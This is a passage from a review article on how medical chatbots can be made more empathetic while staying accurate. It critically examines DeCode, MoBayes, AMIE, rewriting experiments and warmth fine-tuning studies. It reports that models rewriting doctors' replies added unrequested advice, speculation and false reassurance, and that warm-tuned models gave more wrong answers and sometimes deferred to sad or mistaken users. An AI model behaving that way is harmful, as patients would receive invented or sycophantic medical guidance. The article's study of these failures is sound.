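| DeepSeek R1, hard set | 30.5 | 32.6 | 60.9 | 58.4 |

The paper gives two figures for o3's accuracy with DeCode on the hard set, 54.3 and 60.9. The correct figure is almost certainly 54.3, because the paper lists both beside a gain of 8.7 points over 45.6, which adds up to 54.3.

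Ko and colleagues' system has a module devoted to delivery, but accuracy rose and communication quality fell in every row of their results, by as much as 13.8 points for Claude. This trade-off doesn't support their claim that separating content from delivery allows "independent optimization" of medical accuracy and communicative quality.

The likely cause is length. Ko and colleagues say that DeCode sometimes gives overly detailed answers to simple questions, and its prompts make this hard to avoid. The Formulator is instructed to favour completeness over brevity, and the Synthesizer then tries to give each item its own sentence or paragraph. The Synthesizer's output averages about 1,460 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would be roughly 1,100 words if all of it reached the patient. On the hard set, the four models' communication scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.0 when they answered directly,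 but only from 53.5 to 58.4 inside DeCode. DeCode's format seems to have largely determined how well the replies communicated, whichever model wrote them.

Ko and colleagues also report no adjustment for length, so some of the overall gain may come simply from longer replies.

MuSeR, a rival method, gives another reason to doubt that the separation itself is what helps. It has a model draft an answer, assess it and revise it, without planning content and delivery separately. When Ko and colleagues ran MuSeR with o3 on the hard set, it scored 53.5 for accuracy and 54.1 for communication quality, close to DeCode's 54.3 and 54.2. DeCode scored clearly higher on completeness, at 58.8 against 49.1.

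### Removing one planner at a time

The closest thing to a direct test of separate tuning is an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to find out what it contributes. Ko and colleagues removed the Formulator, which plans content, in one test and the Strategist, which plans delivery, in another. Their results on the hard set, together with o3's direct answers, form a grid.

| | No delivery planner | Delivery planner |
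|---|---|---|
| **No content planner** | Accuracy 45.6, communication 55.5 | Accuracy 47.5, communication 59.0 |
| **Content planner** | Accuracy 52.6, communication 47.7 | Accuracy 54.3, communication 54.2 |

Adding the delivery planner raised communication quality by 3.5 points without a content planner and by 6.5 points with one. Accuracy also rose by just under two points in both cases, but this may be chance because the paper gives no margins of error.

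Adding the content planner raised accuracy by about seven points with or without a delivery planner, but it lowered communication quality by 7.8 points without one and by 4.8 points with one. The delivery planner made up for most of the communication quality lost by adding the content planner.

Developers could therefore adjust DeCode's delivery plan without much worry about accuracy, but they would need to check how the replies read each time they made the content plan more thorough. This makes sense because extra medical content takes up space in a reply, while a better order or plainer wording does not.

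The grid is an imperfect experiment. The top-left cell is o3 answering without any of DeCode's prompts, so it also lacks the Profiler and the Synthesizer's instructions. The conversations are also simulated, and a model grades the replies.

The larger problem is that communication quality is not the same as empathy, and the ablation never made the tone warmer or colder. A better test would keep the Formulator's checklist fixed and vary the tone the Strategist specifies, from brisk to warm to very warm. Researchers could then rate each reply's empathy and count how many checklist items it still includes.

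Developers can also handle emotion in its own step. *RECAP* (2025) describes a module that infers a patient's emotions in five stages that clinicians can inspect. In blind comparisons, trainee oncologists preferred its replies to those of other methods 76–88% of the time. The structured reasoning improved results by 28% for a model with 8 billion parameters but by only 5% for one with 120 billion. If that pattern holds for larger models, a separate emotion step may add little to the best ones.

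### Keeping the language model out of medical decisions

In DeCode, the same language model plans the content and writes the reply, so the reply may not follow the plan. Some developers have tried to prevent this by not letting the language model make any medical decisions.

*MoBayes* (Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues, 2026) gives those decisions to a statistical module. The module keeps a probability for each disease on its list and updates these probabilities after each answer. It then picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty most, and stops when one disease's probability passes a set threshold or the questions run out. The language model only phrases the questions and converts the patient's answers into a standard form. It receives a rough signal of the system's confidence, which may affect its tone, but has no access to the probabilities.

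With a small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, this system ranked the right diagnosis first for 78% of 50 simulated patients, compared with 60% for the larger GPT-5.4 working alone. The system's performance also changed little when the simulated patients were distrustful, dazed, verbose or overanxious, while GPT-5.4's fell sharply. Separating the two tasks seems to have made the medical reasoning less sensitive to how patients spoke. However, Kesmen and colleagues' main results concern diagnosis and don't show whether patients would find the questions kind.

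This protection also prevents the system from using information that a patient volunteers outside the question it has asked. If someone answers a question about knee swelling and adds "I'm on warfarin, by the way", the statistical module would ignore this important detail. That harms accuracy, and it would probably harm empathy too, since patients notice when nobody responds to what they have said.

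*Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026) uses a similar division to generate artificial medical dialogues. A clinical workflow selects each question the doctor asks, giving priority to mandatory and high-risk ones, and a language model words the question.

The strictest separation is in LENOHA, a system built for people awaiting a tooth extraction or a gastroscopy and described in *A Locally Executable AI System for Improving Preoperative Patient Communication* (Sato, Matsushita and colleagues, 2025). A classifier sorts each message as a clinical question or small talk. For clinical questions, the system returns an answer word for word from a list that clinicians have checked. Small talk goes to a small language model. The classifier sorted 98.3% of 400 test messages correctly, but that figure doesn't show how often the stored answer suited the question.

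Sato and colleagues argue that mixing small talk with medical reasoning is risky. They cite an experiment in which adding small talk to medical exam questions lowered ChatGPT-3.5's accuracy from 66.8% to 56.6%. That model is very old, and the experiment tested small talk in the question, not warmth in the answer.

LENOHA answers clinical questions with stored text, so its language model can't distort the answers. But many messages are both clinical and emotional. A patient who asks, "I'm terrified of choking, can I be asleep for it?" would get the same stored answer about sedation as someone who was merely curious. Clinicians could help by writing every stored answer kindly, but the answers still couldn't respond to what a particular patient had said.

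### Separate agents in live consultations

Planning in steps also takes time. Ko and colleagues estimate that DeCode needs about 45 seconds per reply, which costs about 4 cents. Planning content takes 12.5 seconds, planning delivery 12.1 and writing the reply 20.8. They assume the model writes 70 tokens per second, so a faster one would cut the delay. A patient might wait 45 seconds for a written answer, but not in conversation.

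*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's AMIE system that divides the work between two agents. A Dialogue Agent chats with the patient and replies within a few seconds. A second, slower agent reads clinical guidelines, drafts four treatment plans and merges them into one, with a target of no more than a minute. The Dialogue Agent then works from the latest plan. The split is mainly for speed, and the Dialogue Agent still makes medical decisions, such as what to ask next.

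Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues (2026) used a similar design for video consultations in *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice*. A Talker agent speaks with the patient and maintains rapport, while a Clinical Planner agent tracks symptoms and possible diagnoses and prompts the Talker to cover what remains. During development, the researchers found that two agents balanced fluency and careful reasoning better than one, because the two tasks had "conflicting requirements".

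They also tested the system without its Planner. Ten junior doctors played patients and rated each consultation, with 30 consultations per version. Removing the Planner lowered the average score in every category, including communication and empathy, whereas removing DeCode's content planner improved communication. The results may differ because DeCode puts its whole checklist into one long reply, while the Talker can spread the Planner's points over a conversation. Without the Planner, consultations were also shorter and the system left most of the work to in-person doctors, which could easily have seemed uncaring.

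The empathy scores are not very reliable, though. For ten of the scenarios, two different actors rated the systems and the human doctors. Their agreement on which was more empathetic was 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their agreement on how well each one addressed the patient's concerns was –0.06.

In *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended the design with an agent that monitors video and audio for physical signs. The Talker also no longer waits for the Planner to finish, which cut the average delay from 21.4 seconds to 2.6 seconds. In simulated consultations graded by a model, the full system scored 87% and the Talker alone scored 71%.

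The same paper compares the full system with ten human doctors across 100 scenarios. Clinicians who reviewed the recordings gave the system 82% for empathy and the doctors 71%, but ratings from the actors who played the patients did not differ significantly. The doctors had to keep their cameras off, which may have made it harder for them to show empathy. The comparison did not include the version without a Planner, so it can't show how separate planning affected empathy.

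A Talker that doesn't wait for the Planner can reply before the medical plan is updated. Nagda and colleagues limit the Planner to one round of deep reasoning every ten seconds, and they reduce the risk by having it set broad goals that rarely change. But a patient who mentions black stools in passing could still get a soothing reply before the Planner has identified an emergency.

When Shah and colleagues reviewed their recordings, they also found that their system stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions, and in a depression case it failed to screen properly for self-harm. The human doctors spoke less fluently when they were less confident about the condition, so a patient had some chance of hearing their doubt. A separate delivery component can hide such doubt unless developers pass it on, as Kesmen and colleagues do with their confidence signal.

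## Rewriting an existing medical answer to add empathy

A developer can start from a finished answer instead of planning content and delivery separately. A clinician writes the reply, and a language model rewrites it in a kinder tone. The clinician has already decided what is medically right, so the model doesn't have to. Anyone can also compare the two versions line by line, which is much easier than judging an answer a chatbot wrote by itself.

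Even when this method works perfectly, somebody has to write the original reply, so it doesn't give patients a chatbot that can answer at any hour. Any mistake in the original will probably also remain in the rewrite, where the patient will read it in a more comforting tone.

### Luo and colleagues' editing experiment

Luo and colleagues tested this on doctors' replies to the 163 messages that prostate surgery patients had sent through a hospital's online portal. The replies averaged 66 words and the patients' messages 82. Four models edited the replies: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 14B.

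A simple prompt gave the model the patient's message and the doctor's reply, and asked for a more empathetic version with the same meaning and writing style. An expert who read the results found some factual errors and speculation. The researchers then wrote a refined prompt with these rules:

- Add no medical facts, assumptions or diagnoses.
- Add no follow-up recommendations, advice, warnings or treatment instructions.
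- Add no false reassurance, and no unnecessary doubt or fear.
- Keep the reply at roughly its original length, and change only what would make it warmer or more supportive.

Both prompts made the replies seem much kinder. The model judges preferred the edited version in 91% to nearly 100% of pairs, and the doctor's original in no more than about 3%. When the original won, it was often because the doctor's reply was already detailed and personal, or because the edit had removed something personal, such as a reference to an earlier conversation, which can show that the doctor remembers the patient.

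### Facts lost and added

The doctors' replies contained 934 medical facts, or between five and six each. The table shows what happened to them under the simple prompt.

| Editing model | Original facts kept | Facts in edited replies | Facts the original doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 (92%) | 1,194 | 113 (9%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 (80%) | 1,230 | 260 (21%) |
| Mistral 7B | 732 (78%) | 1,373 | 320 (23%) |
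| Qwen3 14B | 744 (80%) | 1,429 | 355 (25%) |

Gemini did far better than the others, with a fact precision of 0.91, but the researchers also used it to check the facts. The paper gives Llama's size as 8 billion parameters in one place and 70 billion in another, so it is hard to assess the researchers' observation that size made little difference among the three open models.

The open models added the most unsupported content to short replies. When the doctor had written fewer than 200 characters, Qwen3's version contained 1.9 times as many facts on average. For replies of more than 600 characters, the number of facts hardly changed. Mistral's precision was 0.65 on short replies and 0.88 on long ones, while Gemini's stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length. Luo and colleagues suggest that the models treat brief replies as incomplete and add to them. Brief replies are probably also the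 ones a hospital would most want to soften.

### The errors that urologists found

The two urologists flagged these types of error in 32 replies, about a fifth of those Llama edited with the simple prompt.

| Type of error | Replies | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up recommendation the doctor hadn't made | 13 | Needless appointments and anxiety |
| Clinical assumption or speculation | 7 | Loss of trust, possible danger |
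| Clinical inaccuracy | 4 | Loss of trust, possible danger |
| Unnecessary advice | 4 | Distraction from the patient's main concern |
| Unnecessary doubt or fear | 2 | Too much influence on the patient's decisions |
| False reassurance | 2 | Too much influence on the patient's decisions |

In 28 of the 32 replies, the problem was that Llama had added something, and much of what it added was what a kind person might say. Offering another appointment sounds caring, but it is also a medical recommendation and uses up a clinic slot. One edit added a suggestion that a more cushioned bicycle seat could help the patient, which is friendly and probably harmless, but the doctor hadn't said it.

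The urologists' review makes the open models' error rates look less alarming. Llama's edits contained well over 200 additions, but the urologists objected to only 32 replies, so many of the additions were probably harmless. However, the paper doesn't rate how serious the 32 errors were.

The refined prompt has a rule against nearly every type of error in the table. That should help, but Luo and colleagues don't report a matching count of clinical errors for the refined edits. They also developed and tested the rules on the same messages, so the prompt might do worse on new ones, especially outside urology.

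### Asking for more empathy

The table gives the results of Luo and colleagues' test of three levels of requested empathy, with Gemini as the editor.

| Empathy requested | Fact precision | Facts in the edit for each original fact |
|---|---|---|
| "Empathic" | 0.91 | 1.45 |
| "High empathic" | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| "Extreme empathic" | 0.78 | 2.41 |

Fact recall stayed about the same, so the stronger requests led Gemini to add unsupported facts without dropping more of the doctor's own. Precision fell by 11 percentage points from the first level to the second and by only two more at the third.

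The fall in precision understates how much unsupported content patients would read, because the replies also grew. If a doctor's reply had ten facts, the edit at the lowest level would contain about 14 or 15, with one or two unsupported. At the highest level, it would contain about 24, with five unsupported. (These estimates are rough because they combine an average across replies with a precision score that pools them.) The other 19 would all be supported by the original ten, so many of them must repeat or reword the same points, which keeps the precision score up.

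The paper reports no empathy scores for the three levels, so it isn't clear that patients would find the "extreme" replies kinder. Replies from the basic request already beat the doctors' replies in about 95% of pairs, which may have left little room for improvement. The experiment also used only the simple prompt. Repeating it with the refined prompt would be useful, since that prompt's rules limit additions and length but leave the model free to change the tone.

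### Editing compared with writing from scratch

Luo and colleagues also compared editing with having Gemini answer the patient without seeing the doctor's reply. Their ranking of the methods by facts was the reverse of their ranking by empathy.

| Method | Fact recall | Fact precision | Empathy ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's reply | 1 by definition | 1 by definition | Lowest |
| Edited with the refined prompt | 0.99 | 0.93 | Third |
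| Edited with the simple prompt | 0.95 | 0.89 | Second |
| Written from scratch | 0.39 | 0.40 | Highest |

They describe this as a "fundamental tension" between empathy and factuality. The table is weaker evidence for that than it appears to be.

Gemini's low scores for writing from scratch show that its answers differed from the doctor's, not that they were wrong. Suppose a patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen, and the doctor replies, "Don't take it. Use paracetamol." A chatbot that hasn't seen this reply writes, "Don't take it, because it raises the risk of bleeding. Ask your pharmacist which painkiller would suit you." Both answers are reasonable, but the chatbot's contains only one of the doctor's two facts, so its recall is 0.50, and only one of its own three facts appears in the doctor's reply, so its precision is 0.33. A second doctor answering independently might score just as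 badly. Luo and colleagues didn't test this, so 0.39 can't be read as an error rate.

The doctor's reply comes first simply because it matches itself perfectly.

The comparison also seems to rest on only 14 messages, the ones a model had classified as answerable without the patient's records. With Qwen3 as the judge, the refined edits beat the doctor's reply in eight of the 14 pairs and lost none. On all 163 messages, they won 93% of the comparisons.

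The empathy ranking is also less consistent on the full set. The table gives the share of pairs won by edits made with each prompt, and most of the remaining pairs were ties.

| Editing model | Qwen3 as judge: simple | Qwen3 as judge: refined | Llama 3 as judge: simple | Llama 3 as judge: refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 28% | 65% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 63% | 9% | 96% | 4% |
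| Mistral 7B | 18% | 25% | 75% | 24% |
| Qwen3 14B | 56% | 3% | 97% | 3% |

Luo and colleagues' claim that the more restricted version consistently seemed less empathetic was false for Gemini and Mistral when Qwen3 was the judge. They consider Qwen3 the better-calibrated judge. Writing from scratch wasn't always the most empathetic method either, since Qwen3 14B's simple edits scored higher for empathy than its from-scratch answers with both judges.

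Gemini with the refined prompt therefore looks like the best option. It kept almost all the facts on the 14 messages, and it may have lost little or no empathy on the full set. Confirming this would require measuring its fact precision on all 163 messages and having patients compare the replies.

### Plain language and empathy

Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026), in *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, compared rewriting a doctor's answer with prompting a model to write a better one itself. They used 50 questions from US government health websites and 50 from an online consultation service, where patients had written to real doctors. The models worked under three prompts:

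- The base prompt asked for an answer in a formal, scientific tone.
- The "empathy" prompt asked for simple words, short sentences and better readability scores.
- The rephrasing prompt supplied the doctor's answer and asked for a clearer version in a supportive tone, with the same meaning and no new information.

The paper's main text describes the "empathy" prompt as asking for emotional awareness, but the wording in the appendix doesn't mention feelings, so the results for this prompt reflect plain language rather than emotional awareness.

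Barone and colleagues measured whether the meaning had changed by converting each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculating how closely the lists for two answers matched, with 1 being a perfect match. As they acknowledge, this method can miss a wrong dose or a missing detail, so it is much cruder than comparing the answers fact by fact.

They measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the US school grade a reader needs:

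Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

A general-purpose classifier then labelled the sentiment of each answer, from very negative to very positive. Experts rated accuracy from 1 to 5, and patients rated how supportive and reassuring the tone felt on the same scale. These are GPT-5's results on the consultation questions.

| Measure | Doctor | Base prompt | "Empathy" prompt | Rephrasing |
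|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the doctor's answer | 1 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Reading grade | 12.5 | 17.6 | 13.1 | 10.7 |
| Answers labelled very negative | 6% | 28% | 16% | 0% |
| Accuracy, rated by experts | 5.0 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| Emotional tone, rated by patients | 4.65 | 4.75 | 4.88 | 4.96 |

Rephrasing scored highest on similarity, as expected, because only the rephrasing prompt included the doctor's answer. It also made the answers easier to read and more pleasant for patients. Barone and colleagues conclude that rephrasing is the most effective approach and preserves clinical meaning.

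The experts' accuracy scores suggest the opposite, but they are too unreliable to show that rephrasing caused harm. The rephrased answers from all four models in this part of the study averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.83, which is what two ratings of 1 and 5 would produce. One expert probably thought the answers were excellent and another thought they were terrible. Another result in the same set, a mean of 4.00 with a standard deviation of 2.83, is impossible on a scale from 1 to 5.

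The results for the "empathy" prompt are a little more consistent. Experts rated all four models 1.0 to 3.5 points less accurate with it than with the base prompt, while patients rated the tone of all four slightly higher. Simplifying medical language may remove qualifications that experts consider important. With so few experts, though, these results only justify running a larger study.

The sentiment scores are a weak measure of empathy because an accurate description of a serious disease is bound to contain negative words. On the government website questions, the classifier labelled 82% of Claude's base answers very negative, which Barone and colleagues attribute to Claude's cautious, hedged wording.

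Plain language alone may make a text seem more caring. In *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, 100 patients compared dental X-ray reports with two simplified versions and rated both simplified versions as more respectful and more empathetic towards their level of understanding. That is a narrower question than whether the writer cared about their fears, but a developer who wants a kinder chatbot could reasonably start by removing jargon.

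### Rewriting clinical notes and scan reports

Patients in many countries can now read the notes that clinicians write about them. These notes are harder to rewrite than replies to patients because they are full of abbreviations and half-sentences that the model has to interpret.

In *Generative artificial intelligence writing open notes* (2024), Kharko, McMillan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite three fictional notes by general practitioners, on diabetes, depression and suspected bowel cancer. The prompt was a single sentence asking for an understandable and empathic note. The original notes had only four phrases that signalled empathy, while the rewritten ones had many and were much longer. The diabetes note grew from 122 words to 488 with GPT-3.5 and 373 with GPT-4.

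Six GPs reviewed the results. All would have used GPT-4's notes on depression and cancer unchanged, but only three would have used its diabetes note, and none would have used GPT-3.5's. One pointed out that the rewritten notes "strongly recommend" weight loss, which the original didn't imply. Another complained that a note had left out the whole physical examination. A third objected to politely telling patients not to hesitate to get in touch, because it would create expectations of access to care that English general practice couldn't meet.

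The rewritten notes also scored several school grades harder to read, partly because of how the readability formula works. It counts clipped phrases and abbreviations as short sentences and short words, so a note can get an easy reading grade even if most patients couldn't understand it.

In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 63 psychiatric notes from German outpatient clinics "in empathetic language". The prompt limited each note to information and judgements that the psychiatrist had explicitly stated. The rewritten notes were 39% longer on average, and a close reading of 20 revealed 134 errors.

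| Type of error | Errors | Notes affected (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Speculation | 55 | 19 |
| Exaggerated emotion | 13 | 7 |
| Misread psychological symptoms | 15 | 9 |
| Misread psychiatric terms | 14 | 12 |
| Unclear or misleading sentence structure | 15 | 11 |
| Misread abbreviations or terminology | 12 | 10 |
| Actions or traits attributed to the wrong person | 10 | 8 |

Some of these errors come from trying to sound caring. For example, "supportive conversation" became a "compassionate conversation" that addressed any concerns the patient may have had. Others could occur in any plain-language explanation of the notes. GPT-3.5 rendered "n3", a package size for an antidepressant, as an instruction to take it three times a day. It also rewrote "No suicidality" as the patient not expressing suicidal thoughts, which leaves out intentions and behaviour.

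The study can't show how many errors came from the request for empathy because it didn't test a prompt for plain language alone. The reviewers' agreement was also slightly below the usual standard, and GPT-3.5 is far weaker than current models. Still, 19 of the 20 notes contained speculation despite an explicit rule against it, so developers who rely on rules like those in Luo and colleagues' refined prompt should check that their model follows them.

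Rewriting a medical text can make it misleading even when nobody asks for empathy. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, radiologists and general practitioners checked simplified reports before any patients read them and judged 10.5% potentially misleading. An experiment on empathy therefore needs a comparison answer rewritten in plain language without added empathy. Otherwise, researchers may blame a kinder tone for errors that simplification caused.

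### Doctors revising a model's draft

A model can instead write the first draft and a doctor correct it. Kokita, Haruna and colleagues (2026), in *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, tried this with answers to 15 questions about end-of-life care from fictional intensive-care patients and their families. Fifteen doctors, 15 nurses and 15 people from outside healthcare rated the answers without knowing who had written them. The doctors and nurses gave these median scores, out of 5.

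| Answer written by | Medical validity | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5 alone | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5, then revised by a doctor | 4.0 | 4.3 |

The revised answers scored highest on both qualities, and the people from outside healthcare also found them the most empathetic. So a doctor's revision can apparently improve a reply's content while making it seem more caring. But the raters agreed with one another only weakly, particularly about medical validity. Kokita and colleagues also note that they can't separate the effects of GPT-5's draft, the doctor's revision, and having two stages. Doctors might have improved their answers just as much by revising their own first drafts.

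In Kokita and colleagues' study, GPT-5 and the doctors scored the same for empathy when they worked alone, whereas models easily beat the doctors in Luo and colleagues' study. This is probably because Kokita and colleagues' doctors were told to be empathetic and were writing for a study, while the urology patients received ordinary messages from busy clinicians. Some of the empathy that editing adds may be what doctors would have written themselves if they had time.

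### Rewritten answers as training data

Developers also use rewriting to produce training examples. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) draws on real medical questions and answers from the internet, where doctors often reply very briefly. In part of the data, a model rewrote only the doctor's reply, with instructions to show empathy and keep the medical knowledge. In the rest, it rewrote both sides, so that a distressed patient received a reassuring answer. Palepu and colleagues rewrote consultations for AMIE with a similar prompt, which asked for every message from the doctor to be "warm, empathetic and varied" and for all clinically relevant details to stay the same.

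No doctor reads each of these replies before it reaches a patient, as one could in a hospital, so errors in the rewriting can affect every later conversation. The open models in Luo and colleagues' experiment also invented the most in brief replies. If the prompt always calls for reassurance, the model will reassure even patients who ought to be worried. Unless developers check the facts in the rewritten replies before training, a model could learn to give unfounded advice and comfort along with the warmer tone.

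## Whether training a model to be warmer makes it less accurate

A model trained on warm replies may become less accurate even if every reply is accurate. Fine-tuning changes the weights that hold the model's medical knowledge, and the model then has to answer questions that the examples didn't cover. Two research groups have tested this. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy to the warmth, and Shi and colleagues attribute it to the fine-tuning itself, but their results conflict less than their conclusions do.

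### How Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues started with about 100,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had donated to a public collection. They filtered out unsuitable content and sorted the rest into six types, including factual questions, requests for advice and requests that ChatGPT had refused. They sampled equally from each type, which gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 replies. They kept the refusals so that the models wouldn't learn to comply with harmful requests.

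GPT-4o then rewrote each reply in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend". The researchers told it to validate the user's feelings, offer reassurance and say "we", while keeping every factual detail and adding little. They compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals. Models in Luo and colleagues' editing experiment often changed a doctor's facts even when told to keep the meaning, so 50 replies is a small sample to check.

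They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. ("8B" means eight billion weights.) SocioT Warmth scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the data and then levelled off, so the researchers used the versions from the end of the second pass. People also rated the new models' replies as warmer, so the experiment is a sound test of warmth. It is a less certain test of empathy, because SocioT Warmth is a poor guide to whether readers feel understood.

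### More errors on all four tests

Each model answered the same questions before and after the training.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 500 | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and other false claims | 125 | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 |

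The error rate rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, after adjusting for differences between tests and models. The original models got between 4% and 35% of the questions wrong, depending on the test, so this was a relative increase of about 60%.

The models answered in their own words instead of choosing from a list of options. The researchers also rephrased the MedQA questions to sound more like a chatbot user's, so that "A 15-year-old boy presents with" became "My brother, a 15-year-old". The resulting test is closer to how people ask for medical advice than an ordinary exam is.

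Ibrahim and colleagues' summary of their work includes an example about the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models call it a hoax, but a warm model replied that "it's fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief!"

GPT-4o marked an answer correct if any part of it matched the right answer, and incorrect only if it gave the wrong answer or contradicted the right one. A soothing reply that never committed to a diagnosis could therefore have passed, in which case the test would understate the harm to accuracy. Two of the researchers marked a sample of 235 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of them.

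### Where "10 to 30 percentage points" comes from

According to the paper's abstract, warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* repeats the range and gives medical advice as an example. But the average rise, 7.43 points, and the rise on MedQA, 8.6 points, were both below that range.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the results for each model, which make the range easier to understand. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost, averaged over the four tests.

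| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Sad, with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |

The full experiment had 90 combinations of model and message type. Accuracy fell by ten points or more in about a third of them, nearly all involving Mistral-Small or Qwen-32B. The abstract's range therefore describes the worst third of the results. On plain questions, only Mistral-Small lost more than ten points.

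### Sad users and mistaken users

To make the messages more personal, the researchers added remarks about the user's mood, the user's relationship with the chatbot or how much was at stake. Sadness had the largest effect, widening the gap in error rates between the warm models and the originals from 7.43 percentage points on plain questions to 11.9. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. The gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the chatbot.

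The larger drop in accuracy with sad users came from three of the five models. Before warmth training, Qwen-32B answered about 82% of questions correctly whether or not the user was sad. Afterward, it answered 73% of plain questions correctly but 61% of those from sad users. Mistral-Small and GPT-4o lost less accuracy with sad users than on plain questions.

In another condition, the user named a wrong answer and claimed to believe it. The warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals'. In the same analysis, it was already 7.6 points higher when the user stated no belief, so only the remaining 3.4 points reflect a greater tendency to give in to the user. When the user was both emotional and mistaken, the gap was 12.1 points.

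### Ruling out other causes

To test whether the warm models had become worse at everything, Ibrahim and colleagues gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Most scores hardly changed, but Llama-8B's score on MMLU fell from 63.8% to 55.2%. The models also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so the training hadn't weakened their safeguards in general.

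Reply length also explains little of the loss in accuracy. The warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter replies contained slightly more errors. After adjusting for length, warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

The handling of refusals may explain more of the measured loss in accuracy in the two Llama models. On three of the tests, including MedQA, the researchers identified refusals by phrases such as "I cannot" and "as an AI" and left them out of the scores. On MedQA, the original Llama-8B refused 708 times in 14,000 replies, and the warm version refused 56 times. If the original refused mostly hard questions, leaving those out would have made it look more accurate than it was. This can't explain the large losses in Mistral-Small and Qwen-32B, which refused slightly more often after the training.

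### Training models to be cold

The most important check on whether fine-tuning itself reduced accuracy was the cold control, in which models were trained on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten to be concise, direct and emotionally neutral. These cold models mostly kept their accuracy, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the comparisons.

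Judging by an earlier version of their paper, Ibrahim and colleagues seem to have made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If so, the cold replies would also lack any fact that GPT-4o lost while adding warmth, which would make lost facts an unlikely explanation for the warm models' errors.

This control has two weaknesses. First, the researchers trained only Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o to be cold, leaving no comparison for Llama-8B or for Mistral-Small, which lost the most accuracy on plain questions. Second, they had to train the cold GPT-4o at a lower learning rate (a multiplier of 0.1, against 0.25 for the warm version). The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights, so the cold GPT-4o may have stayed accurate partly because its weights changed less.

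A cold style might also improve accuracy by itself. Llama-70B answered 78% of plain questions correctly before the cold training and 85% afterwards. If concise, factual replies are good training material, they could offset damage that fine-tuning does. The cold model would then show no loss of accuracy, and the researchers would attribute too much of the warm model's loss to warmth. Training on the original replies would have tested this.

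### The same conversations without a change of tone

Shi and colleagues ran that test on three models with about 8 billion weights each: Llama-8B, Qwen3-8B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1. They took 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and followed Ibrahim and colleagues' instructions to produce the warm replies for comparison.

The table includes two medical tests. MedQA was multiple choice this time, while Medical-o1 required written answers, which GPT-4o compared with reference answers. CounselBench contains questions about mental health, and GPT-4o rated the empathy of the replies from 1 to 5.

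| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Llama-8B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| MedQA | Qwen3-8B | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Medical-o1 | Llama-8B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| Medical-o1 | Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Medical-o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| CounselBench (empathy) | Llama-8B | 3.47 | 3.25 | 4.28 |
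| CounselBench (empathy) | Qwen3-8B | 3.95 | 3.04 | 4.00 |
| CounselBench (empathy) | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.55 | 3.19 | 4.49 |

Most of the loss in medical accuracy occurred without any change of tone. Training on warm replies instead of the original ones changed the medical scores by no more than two percentage points and raised empathy scores by about a point or more. With only 500 MedQA questions, an average loss of two or three points across the three models could go undetected by chance, but a loss as large as 8.6 points is unlikely to.

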